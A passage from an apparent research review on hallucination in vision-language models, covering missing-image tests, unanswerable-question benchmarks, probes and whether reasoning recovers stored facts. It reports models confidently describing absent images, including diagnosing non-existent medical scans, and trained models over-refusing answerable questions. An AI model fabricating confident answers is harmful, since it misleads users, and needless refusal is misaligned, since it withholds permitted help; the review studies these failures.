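This establishes that guessing raises scores, but not how much hallucination the incentive causes, because the paper doesn't compare models trained under different grading schemes. Benchmarks can influence training indirectly, since developers want high scores. An outcome reward does so directly, by using the same right-or-wrong grading to update the model's weights. OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn to be overconfident even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

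### Questions about missing images

Researchers can test for guessing by asking a model about an image without supplying one. No amount of visual knowledge would help the model answer, so the right response is to say that the image is missing.

OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. After o3, OpenAI had added training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including some with important content removed from the user's request, and had rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

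The drop fits the theory that rewards encourage or discourage guessing. But OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, and the test closely resembles the new training tasks. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable text questions, where the share that the models correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%.

The gain on missing images also didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time when the image was missing. GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time when the prompt strictly prescribed the form of the answer, for instance "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time when the requirements were lenient. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining, but that can't fully explain the 54% rate under lenient requirements.

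OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more recent result from a similar test, in which a task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Other companies' models also answer questions about missing images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 such questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly add for benchmarks, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

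These answers often earn points. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six image and video benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (48%) without the images and 76% with them. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice. Still, a model that pointed out the missing image every time would have scored zero.

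Training may also give a model little incentive to check whether it has an image at all. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) calculates that ignoring the image raises a model's training error by at most I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the model has the question Q. This is small when the answer can largely be predicted from the question's wording.

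One result in *Mirage* doesn't fit the idea that models deliberately guess when an image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They infer that when the model proceeds as if an image were there, it uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. This is compatible with the incentive theory, because training can instil a habit of answering without the model ever estimating its chance of being wrong. But the model would then differ from the student in Kalai and colleagues' comparison, who makes calculated guesses in an exam.

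### Questions that the image cannot settle

A model may also answer when it has an image that doesn't contain what the question asks for. In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues collected 12,158 such questions about 2,334 images and sorted them into four types. The examples below are about a photograph of elephants near water. The last column gives the average refusal rate of five open models on a sample of 1,000 questions.

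| Type | Number | Example | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on outside context | 3,122 | Why are the elephants gathering by the water? | 30.4 |
| False premise | 2,623 | How do they keep warm in the blizzard? | 66.6 |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Does the scene evoke the connectedness of all life? | 3.5 |
| Vague description | 2,430 | What colour is the thing behind them? | 12.2 |

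Across the full benchmark, 28 models refused 21.3% of the questions on average. QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model, refused the fewest (7.4%), and Llama-3.2-90B the most (55.3%). Larger models refused only slightly more often than smaller ones.

The average makes models look worse than they are. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, so the questions that models find easiest to refuse are largely missing. Almost a third of the questions are subjective, such as whether a photograph of elephants evokes the connectedness of life, and answering yes to that is hardly a hallucination. The benchmark also doesn't test missing knowledge. Nobody could tell from the photograph why the elephants came to the water, whereas a guide could name the glacier. A model might learn to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the image and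 still guess when it lacks knowledge that other people have.

An experiment with noisy images provides clearer evidence of misplaced confidence. Zhu and colleagues added two kinds of visual noise to the pictures and asked five models the same questions. Every model refused less often with either kind of noise, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points, whereas a cautious model should refuse at least as often when it can see less. The researchers suggest that the models could still make out parts of the picture and mistook this for understanding. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) similarly found that leading models abstained when the evidence was absent but tried to interpret it when it was degraded or contradictory.

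Zhu and colleagues then used four methods to train three small models on examples of honest and dishonest replies. Refusal rates were 13% to 29% before training and 83% to nearly 100% after it, while scores on MMMU, a set of academic questions about images, fell by about three points at most. The tendency to answer is therefore easy to change, as the incentive theory predicts.

But the models didn't necessarily learn to identify what was missing. The quality of the reasons they gave for refusing fell in ten of the eleven combinations of model and method. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to imitate honest replies, it dropped from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. Every question in the benchmark is unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Another benchmark, MM-UPD, avoids this problem by pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable one. *Dr. No* (2026) explains that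 MM-UPD's "dual accuracy" gives credit only if the model answers the answerable question correctly and declines the unanswerable one.

### Whether a model can tell that it does not know

Penalties for wrong answers only help if the model can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be wrong. A model that mistakes Perito Moreno for Grey Glacier with 95% confidence will answer under any confidence target up to 95%. Every model tested on WorldVQA was badly overconfident, so a penalty would have prevented few errors there unless training also made the models' confidence estimates more accurate.

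There is some evidence that models have a sense of when they don't know, and that later training weakens it. In OpenAI's results on multiple-choice text questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining but much less well after reinforcement learning. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested three leading models on questions about images, using 2,079 examples. The models rarely abstained under ordinary prompts, and simple rules based on a model's confidence did better than letting the model decide whether to answer. The models must therefore have had some usable information about their uncertainty that didn't affect whether they answered.

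A model may also recognise that a question is unanswerable when asked to judge it, yet still answer when asked the question directly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for testing only the prompted judgement, and measures the difference between that judgement and the model's response to the direct question.

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) told three open models to refuse MoHoBench questions if the image lacked enough evidence. This raised refusal rates by 19 to 45 percentage points, so the models were evidently able to refuse many more questions than they had been refusing. However, telling them only to refuse anything that "should not be answered" raised refusals by 18 to 41 points, and in the smallest model this worked better than mentioning evidence. Part of the increase probably came from a greater willingness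 to refuse rather than better recognition of what the image lacks.

*Abstain-R1* (2026), which trained a text model to abstain, found that larger models and stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

### What a refusal costs and what it proves

Refusing too often makes a model less useful. Someone sorting holiday photographs would rather get a guess of "Argentina" that has a 75% chance of being right than no answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes a training method that stopped a model from answering questions about blank images, but the model also declined some questions about valid images.

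The confidence a model should need before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, it often reported serious conditions, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A wrong diagnosis could do far more harm than a mislabelled photograph, so a confidence target of 0.9 or higher would be reasonable for medical images.

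Instead of guessing or refusing, a model could answer, "This is probably in Argentina, but I can't tell which glacier it is," though ordinary grading gives it little reason to hedge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hedging, leaving out details and asking a question are also ways to express uncertainty, but their scoring scheme covers only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

Some refusals, such as those of closed models asked to identify people, reflect policy rather than ignorance. Counting these as admissions of ignorance would credit a model with self-knowledge it hasn't shown, and counting them as missing knowledge would underestimate what it has stored. Suresh and colleagues therefore classify refusals by whether the model cites a lack of evidence, a safety concern or no clear reason. Their questions were harmless, but an instruction to refuse only harmful requests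 still raised refusals by 10 to 13 points in the smallest model. It made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

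## Tests that tell the causes apart

If a model answers "Chile" for the photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier, the answer alone does not reveal the cause. A researcher can keep the model and the question fixed, supply one thing the model may have lacked, and see whether the answer changes. If "Chile" becomes "Argentina" once the question names the glacier, the model had the fact, and the problem lay somewhere between the picture and the name. The four explanations predict different results:

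| Explanation | Add the name | Add the fact | Show the image again or more clearly | Reward "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Helps only if the name was missing | Corrects the answer | No change | No prediction |
| Linking failure | Corrects the answer | Corrects the answer | Little change | No prediction |
| Neglect of the image | Helps if the model had misnamed the thing | Corrects the answer | Corrects the answer | No prediction |
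| Trained guessing | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Wrong answers become refusals |

Adding the glacier's name to the prompt cannot separate the first two explanations by itself, because it helps both a model that never learned what the glacier looks like and one that recognised the glacier but did not retrieve its country. The researcher has to check first whether the model recognises the glacier. Adding the fact corrects almost any error, because the prompt then contains the answer, so it is most useful after the name has failed to help.

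### A sequence of checks

Vo and colleagues built such a sequence for four open models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They took questions from PopVQA, the set that Cohen and colleagues built, and questions about plants and animals from another collection. They removed yes-or-no questions and any question that one of the models answered correctly when the picture was blank. This left 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 about species. Each model then went through these steps:

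1. The researchers asked whether the picture showed the right thing, giving its name, and then whether it showed each of three other things of the same kind, such as three other mammals. Unless the model answered yes to the first question and no to the other three, they labelled the case an "unknown entity".
2. If the model passed, they asked the original question. A correct answer counted as a success.
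3. If the answer was wrong, they asked again with the name in the question and the picture still in view. A correct answer now meant an "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one an "unknown fact".

These collections lack pictures too poor to recognise, so the researchers made some by blurring, compressing and shrinking pictures and adding noise, in stages, until the model stopped recognising the subject. The number of these "visual-evidence failures" is therefore artificial, and the proportions below leave them out. Each range covers the four models.

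| Outcome | Species (% of questions) | PopVQA (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Success | up to 20.8 | up to 34.9 |

These are shares of all questions, including those the models got right. The ranges imply that unknown facts account for about 52% to 77% of failures for species and 46% to 58% for PopVQA. Unrecallable facts account for 13% to 32% of failures across the two sets.

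The "unknown fact" label is fairly well supported, since misreading the picture can't explain why a model fails even with the name in the question. But the label depends on a single attempt, and some of the expected answers are hard to match. One question asks what a horse lubber grasshopper uses to ward off predators besides chemical deterrents, and the reference answer is "visual and auditory elements". A model could know something about the insect's defences and still fail that question. Removing questions that any model could answer without the picture also removes some of the best-known facts, which probably raises the share of unknown ones.

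The "unrecallable fact" label is less reliable. Saying yes to "Is this Mukden Palace?" is easier than producing the name, especially when the alternatives are random landmarks, so some models may have passed the recognition check without being able to name the subject. For those models, adding the name would have supplied missing visual knowledge. Such cases are not linking failures as Ashok and colleagues use the term, because their models had to name the subject themselves. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the check while understanding the subject too coarsely to answer the question. They also did not try adding the name in the "unknown entity" cases, so some of those might have been correctable too.

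### Predicting the cause and choosing a remedy

Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict each outcome from the model's internal vectors, recorded before it wrote anything. They scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. A probe with no information scores roughly the percentage of positive cases.

| What the probe had to predict | Best probe | Random baseline |
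|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether the picture is too poor or the subject unknown | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the answer will be correct | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether a fact is unknown or unrecallable | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because all the poor pictures had added blur and noise and the others did not, so a probe could score well just by detecting the damage. The last row matters more for the dispute over missing knowledge, since the probes could barely distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it has but fails to reach. The vectors may not contain that difference before the answer begins, or the single-attempt labels may be too noisy for a probe to learn from.

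The researchers then used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, and GPT-5 carried it out. For a poor picture, GPT-5 made a cleaner version. For an unknown entity, it supplied a name and a short description. For an unrecallable fact, it rewrote the question to include the original model's own guess at the name. For an unknown fact, it supplied one to three relevant facts. The original model then answered again.

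Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 6.3% to 45.6% on species, and Gemma 3 went from 31.0% to 63.9% on PopVQA. Supplying facts produced the largest part of the gain in most cases, as expected if missing facts were the most common problem. Rewriting the question also helped. It added no facts, so that part of the gain must have come from knowledge the models already had.

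The experiment shows that help from a stronger model works, but not how much of the benefit comes from matching the remedy to the error. Measuring that would require a comparison with giving every question the same help, such as a name and a few facts. Since the probes hardly distinguished unknown facts from unrecallable ones, they probably often selected the wrong remedy in those two cases. Even with help, the models got between 36% and 60% of the questions wrong. One likely reason is that GPT-5 wrote its facts about whatever name the model had guessed, without seeing the picture.

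### Atomic questions

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test on larger models in *SimpleVQA*, a benchmark of 2,025 factual questions in Chinese and English. For each question, they wrote an "atomic question" that asks only for the basic fact on which the original depends. For example, the atomic question for "In what year was the person in the image born?" is "Who is the person in the image?" They selected 569 difficult questions that differed from their atomic versions, and tested three models on the original question, the atomic question, and the original with the atomic answer as a hint.

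| Model | Original (%) | Atomic (%) | Original with hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 56.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7 | 59.6 | 64.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 55.4 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The hint raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points, eliminating a net 12% of GPT-4o's errors, 26% of Qwen's and 33% of InternVL's. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to missing background knowledge, which is probably too broad, because SimpleVQA also covers counting, positions and mathematics, and a model can fail at those for other reasons. They attribute failures on the atomic question to poor understanding of the image, but a model may see a face clearly and never have learned whose it is.

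Text-only models also received the question and the hint without the picture. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 62.7%, about the same as GPT-4o with both the picture and the hint, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.0%. For many of these questions, the picture seems to add little once the model has the name. A better look at the picture would not fix most of the remaining errors.

In another experiment, they gave text-only models the benchmark's questions without the picture or the hint. o1-preview declined to answer 74% of the questions and got 22% wrong, while Qwen-Max declined 22% and got 71% wrong. Both models lacked the picture, but Qwen-Max gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The number of errors caused by missing knowledge therefore depends partly on how often the model guesses instead of declining to answer.

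### When the name helps and when it does not

*Beyond Entity Recognition* compares questions where a name should help a lot with questions where it should not. Its benchmark, VC-VQA, has 30,000 questions. Two thirds are about someone or something in the supplied picture, often one person among several. A question may describe a person's appearance and ask for a fact about them, or give a fact and ask what the person who fits it looks like. The other third require a detail from a different picture of the same thing, such as how a building looked in an earlier period.

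Twenty-one models answered with the picture alone, with the names of the relevant people or things, and with the sentence or image that contains the answer. These are their average scores:

| Where the visual detail is | Picture alone (%) | With names (%) | With evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the picture supplied | 38 | 77 | 89 |
| In another picture | 52 | 53 | 82 |

The paper's figures for the effect of names ("39%" and "1%") and for the further effect of evidence across all questions ("18%") are percentage points. Names doubled the average score on the first type of question, and evidence raised the overall average from 69% to 87%.

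Out of every 100 answers to the first type of question, about 62 were wrong. Supplying names corrected 39 of these, and adding evidence corrected another 12. The remaining 11 were wrong even when the prompt contained the answer. For the second type, about 48 out of 100 were wrong. Supplying names corrected one and adding evidence corrected 29, leaving 18. About half of those 18 errors disappeared when the researchers asked directly about the evidence picture, so the models had trouble both reading the pictures and relating one to the other.

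The second type of question gives the clearest evidence in this benchmark of missing visual knowledge, because names made almost no difference. The models still answered half of these questions correctly with the picture alone, perhaps because many details stay the same across pictures.

The 39 points on the first type are harder to interpret because the researchers did not check whether each model could already recognise the subject. The figure therefore combines missing names, linking failures and confusion between people in a group. It may also include refusals. GPT-4o answered only 10.4% of the questions that asked for a fact about a person or thing described by appearance, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 39.9%. When given the names, GPT-4o scored 70.4%. Some of the pictures came from a celebrity collection, and refusing to identify people would produce this pattern.

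### Facts that models know in text

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, began with facts that models could already recall from text. They generated 205,194 candidate facts about species and landmarks and tested models from four families on them without pictures. They kept a fact only if all four families answered correctly in two prompt formats. About one in ten facts passed, and after further checks the benchmark, MM-StableBench, has 19,452 facts.

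The team then gave 15 models a photograph and a question with four options. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 89% and averaged 79%. These scores overstate what the models knew, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses at the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. The average score would mean knowing about 72% of the facts, and the best score about 86%.

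Even the best model failed to recall about one in seven of these facts from the picture, although models of its family had recalled them from text. The average model failed to recall more than a quarter, but some of the smaller models may never have known all the facts, because the text test covered families of models and the 15 models ranged from 0.8 to 38 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 68% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest. The team also did not check whether a model recognised the species or landmark, so the shortfall includes missing visual knowledge as well as linking failures.

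Shi and colleagues repeated each question with new wording, a closer photograph, a more distant photograph, reordered options, and a translation. Average accuracy hardly changed, but individual answers did. Given a closer photograph of a plant, LLaVA-1.5-13B changed its answer from the mint family, which was correct, to the daisy family. Given a more distant photograph of a windmill, Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer for the location from Canada to Norway.

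The team used two measures to look for instability behind correct answers. The margin retention score estimates how much a change in the model's internal vectors reduces its first answer's lead over the other options. It equals 1/(1 + D), where D is the largest proportional loss of that lead, averaged over three layers. If the change removes half the lead at every layer, D is 0.5 and the score is 0.67.

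The other measure, support-structure stability, compares which parts of the model's vectors favour the correct answer before and after the change. The researchers divided each vector into 64 blocks and calculated how strongly each block supported the correct answer over its closest rival. With a_b as the support from block b before the change and t_b as the support after it, the score at each layer is

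2 × Σ min(a_b, t_b) / (Σ a_b + Σ t_b),

which is 1 when the two patterns are identical. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly placed a museum in Brisbane both when the question was reworded and when the photograph was closer. The score was 0.97 for the new wording but only 0.43 for the new photograph.

Models were less reliable on low-scoring facts than on high-scoring ones they answered with similar confidence. When the researchers made repeated random changes to the pictures, the models stayed correct throughout on 97.7% of the high-scoring facts and 89.3% of the low-scoring ones. But the measures also pick up difficulties unrelated to knowledge. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average margin score was 0.83 with a new wording but 0.41 when the options were reordered, even though their order has nothing to do with how well a model knows a plant's family.

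These results, like the repeated attempts in Min and colleagues' study, make it harder to divide facts into known and unknown, because a test with one photograph and one wording labels some facts partly by chance.

### Earlier counts

Earlier studies sorted errors differently, and their categories often do not isolate missing knowledge. In *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) studied six models with 7-billion-parameter backbones. They compared each hallucinated word with the word that the original language model ranked highest at the same point without the picture. If the two matched, they attributed the error to the language prior. They divided the rest into errors copied from training examples, errors of imitated style, and "vision" errors, which include both misreading the picture and failing to recall a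 fact. This method can help measure reliance on the language prior, but it cannot measure the share of errors caused by missing knowledge.

Ghosh and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite questions so that models could answer them without the picture. This is closer to the tests above. They concluded that models generally recognise what a picture shows and have the knowledge they need, but have trouble connecting the two.

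*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the picture with a written list of the objects in it. On a test that asks whether an object is present, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.4% with the picture, and its backbone scored 100% with the list. The list contains the answer, so this mainly shows that the backbone can read it. Still, if an error about an everyday object disappears when the list replaces the picture, it comes from how the model extracts or uses what is in the image, not from a lack of stored facts.

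The same group built QA-FB15K, a set of questions about people, famous buildings and other entities, to test errors that do depend on stored knowledge. Training that brought the adapter's output closer to the vectors of matching captions raised LLaVA's accuracy from 78.4% to about 84% on questions about entities, and from 56.8% to about 59% on questions about relations. Training the model to perceive finer detail did not help with either. Jing and colleagues used the same caption data for the baseline and the adapter training, so new facts are unlikely to explain the gains. This supports the linking view, though the improvement on relations was small.

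The figure of about 51% in *Combating Multimodal LLM Hallucination via Bottom-Up Holistic Reasoning* (Wu, Fei and colleagues, 2025), which tested older models including LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V, is for problems that rely on commonsense knowledge, which is not the same as problems caused by a lack of it. In one example, a model asked whether two people can lift the suitcase in the picture replies that suitcases are designed for easy lifting. The model has general knowledge about suitcases but doesn't take enough account of the one in the picture. Wu and colleagues also trace 47.8% of hallucinated responses to false assumptions in the question, so the two figures are not separate shares of one total.

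Estimates of neglect also vary with the type of question. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined 10,791 questions about attributes the pictured objects lacked. The language prior predicted false answers about colour but not about material, and it did not drive the errors overall.

### Why the shares differ

The tests that supply a name can be compared by the share of wrong answers that the name corrected. For Vo and colleagues, this share covers only cases where the model passed the recognition check. For SimpleVQA and VC-VQA, it is the net change in accuracy.

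| Study | Questions | Errors corrected by the name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Entity Recognition* | Detail in another picture | 2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Difficult factual questions | 12–33 |
| Vo and colleagues | Plants and animals | 13–27 |
| Vo and colleagues | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | 19–32 |
| *Beyond Entity Recognition* | Detail in the picture supplied | 63 |
| Min and colleagues | ViQuAE | about 65 |

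The choice of questions accounts for much of this spread. In VC-VQA the same 21 models produced both the 2% and the 63%. When a question asks for a well-known fact about a face in a crowd, the difficult part is identifying the person, whereas a model asked where on the shore a particular mollusc lives may be unable to answer even with the animal's name. A researcher can therefore make either failed recognition or missing facts look like the main cause of error by choosing which kind of question to write.

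The balance of causes also differs in larger and newer models. On VC-VQA's questions about the supplied picture, giving the model the name of what the picture showed corrected about 59% of Qwen3.5-9B's errors and 75% of those made by the 122-billion-parameter version. The larger model could recall more once it had the name, so more of its errors came from failing to get from the picture to the name. We can therefore infer little about a leading model in 2026 from a proportion measured on LLaVA-1.5.

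Whether a model counts as knowing a fact also depends on how the test defines knowing. Suppose a model recalls a fact in 30% of attempts. Under the single-attempt rule used by Vo and colleagues, the fact counts as known 30% of the time. Under the rule used by Min and colleagues, which requires at least one success in eight attempts, it counts as known 94% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94. Under a rule that requires two successes in a row, it counts as known only 9% of the time.

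The best available estimate is that when small open models answer fairly obscure questions, about half to three quarters of their wrong answers involve a fact that the model does not produce even when it has the name of what is pictured. The other wrong answers include cases where the model could not recognise what was pictured, and some of these also involve missing knowledge. More thorough tests of recall, with several attempts and wordings, would probably lower the estimate of half to three quarters, because the model would produce some weakly stored facts that it had missed before.

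None of these studies used a representative sample of the questions people ask, and most counted refusals and vague answers as errors along with confident falsehoods. They therefore do not show what share of hallucinations in ordinary use comes from missing knowledge. It is reasonable to claim that missing knowledge causes most errors on questions about rare species or little-known landmarks, but there is little evidence that it causes most of the invented objects in descriptions of everyday scenes.

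## Whether thinking before answering recovers stored facts

A model that fails to produce a fact when asked may still have it stored in its weights. The strongest evidence that thinking before answering can recover such facts comes from text-only questions, so it applies to questions about images only by analogy. But it is strong enough to rule out the general claim that reasoning cannot help when a question depends on knowledge.

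### Encoded facts and known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on a set of 2,150 facts built from Wikipedia, to distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot retrieve.

One fact tested was that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and let it continue. They also tried the same passage followed by a question asking for the name. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked, without the passage, who the bassist was and, in reverse, which band Paterson formed with the other three. They worded each of these two questions in two ways.

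Each model answered everything eight times. If c answers to question q were correct and i were incorrect, its grade was g(q) = c / (c + i), which leaves out partial answers and refusals. The definitions are then:

- A model has encoded a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the passage.
- It knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 on all four questions without the passage.

The models took the passage tests without thinking, which made them less likely to work out the answers. They answered the other four questions both with and without thinking.

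These definitions widen the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model needs only one success to count as encoding a fact, while a single failure means it doesn't count as knowing it. For 40% to 50% of the facts that counted as unknown in the larger models, the models failed only the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that the passage gave away, but the passage may still help a model guess. Their main results held when they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99.

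### What thinking recovered

The table gives the results for six of the models as percentages of all facts. The last three columns add up to the first.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but never known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
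| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |

Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall 26% to 34% of the facts even though they had encoded them. With thinking, that share fell to 11% or 12%.

The decisive comparison is between facts that a model had encoded and facts that it had not. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they did not know directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. (One figure caption in the paper gives this range as 5% to 15%, but the paper's own data put GPT-5 mini at about 19%.)

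For the strongest models, the second range depends on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them. GPT-5 mini gives a more reliable comparison because it had failed to encode about 360 facts. Thinking recovered 19% of those, compared with 52% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know directly.

Part of the difference may also come from how close each fact was to counting as known before thinking. An encoded fact could count as unknown because the model got one question out of four wrong, so thinking had to correct only that answer. The model probably failed all four questions for a fact it had never encoded. Comparing encoded and unencoded facts with similar grades before thinking would show how much this matters.

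This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute over reasoning. Thinking let GPT-5 correctly answer questions about another 21.5% of the facts, with no search tool and no change to its weights, so reasoning can correct some errors of knowledge. But facts that the model had not encoded contributed only 0.8%, as the information bound predicts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that in these few cases the model inferred or guessed the answer from other facts, or had encoded the fact without their tests detecting it. They warn that relying on such answers may promote hallucination.

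How much thinking helps depends on how many facts a model has stored. Suppose a model gets 100 facts wrong, and thinking recovers half of those it has stored and a tenth of those it hasn't. Thinking then recovers 42 facts if the model has stored 80 of the 100, but only 18 if it has stored 20.

### Rare facts in text

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded obscure facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 percentage points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

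Zhou and colleagues took models' lower scores on rarer items in WorldVQA as a sign of missing knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro's results weaken that inference, because it also does worse on rarer facts in text even though it has stored nearly all of them. The inference fits smaller models better, since Gemma 3 4B had failed to store many more facts.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when questions followed the direction of the original text and 74% when they reversed it. With four options to choose from, all 13 models did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, so a model can recognise an answer that it fails to produce.

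### Why thinking helps when there is nothing to work out

Saying who played bass in Love and Money requires no reasoning, yet thinking first still helps models answer such questions. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the fact from others, or it might make a stored fact easier to retrieve.

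Models trained to think got the same question right more consistently, which more variety cannot explain. Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only prompted to reason, instead became more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts but less likely to be correct nearly every time. Prompting a model to think step by step may therefore improve recall less than training it to think, although the two groups of models also differ in other ways. Much of the work on images, including the chain-of-thought test by Venhoff and colleagues, relies on prompting.

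In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how thinking aids retrieval, again using only text. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can run with thinking on or off using the same weights. They used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with the names of people and things.

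Their main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It can reveal knowledge that a single answer would miss. If a model's attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of being right, its pass@100 is about 87%. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA. With so many attempts, some successes will be luck, particularly on questions with few plausible answers. The researchers limited lucky successes on EntityQuestions by choosing types of question with many possible answers.

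To summarise the gain over all values of k up to N = 100, they calculated

Ω = Σ k × (ONₖ − OFFₖ) / OFFₖ ÷ Σ k,

where ONₖ and OFFₖ are pass@k with and without thinking. The formula gives more weight to larger k. By this measure, weaker models gained more from thinking. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning gained no more than simple ones, though there were only about 100 multi-step questions. Breaking a problem into steps was evidently not the main benefit.

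### Filler text and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the words "Let me think." repeated until the text was as long as the original. With this filler before its answer, the model did markedly better than with thinking off, and also better than when the phrase appeared only once. The extra length itself must therefore have helped. The researchers call this a computational buffer, because each additional token gives the model more computation before it answers.

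When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with thinking off. It gave the correct year, 2018, after a reasoning chain in which it mostly restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 after filler of the same length. On SimpleQA, performance rose with added filler up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

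Filler never fully matched real thinking, so the researchers tested whether the content of the thinking also helped. They extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking and removed any that restated the question or linked the answer to it. They then gave the model the remaining facts, or meaningless text of similar length, with thinking either on or off. The facts helped in both modes, and on EntityQuestions a short list of them with thinking on did as well as a full chain of thought. The researchers call this effect factual priming: recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve.

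The researchers give the example of a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. It also answered correctly when the researchers gave it the list without the entry for the tenth king. When they gave it filler text instead, it named the seventh king.

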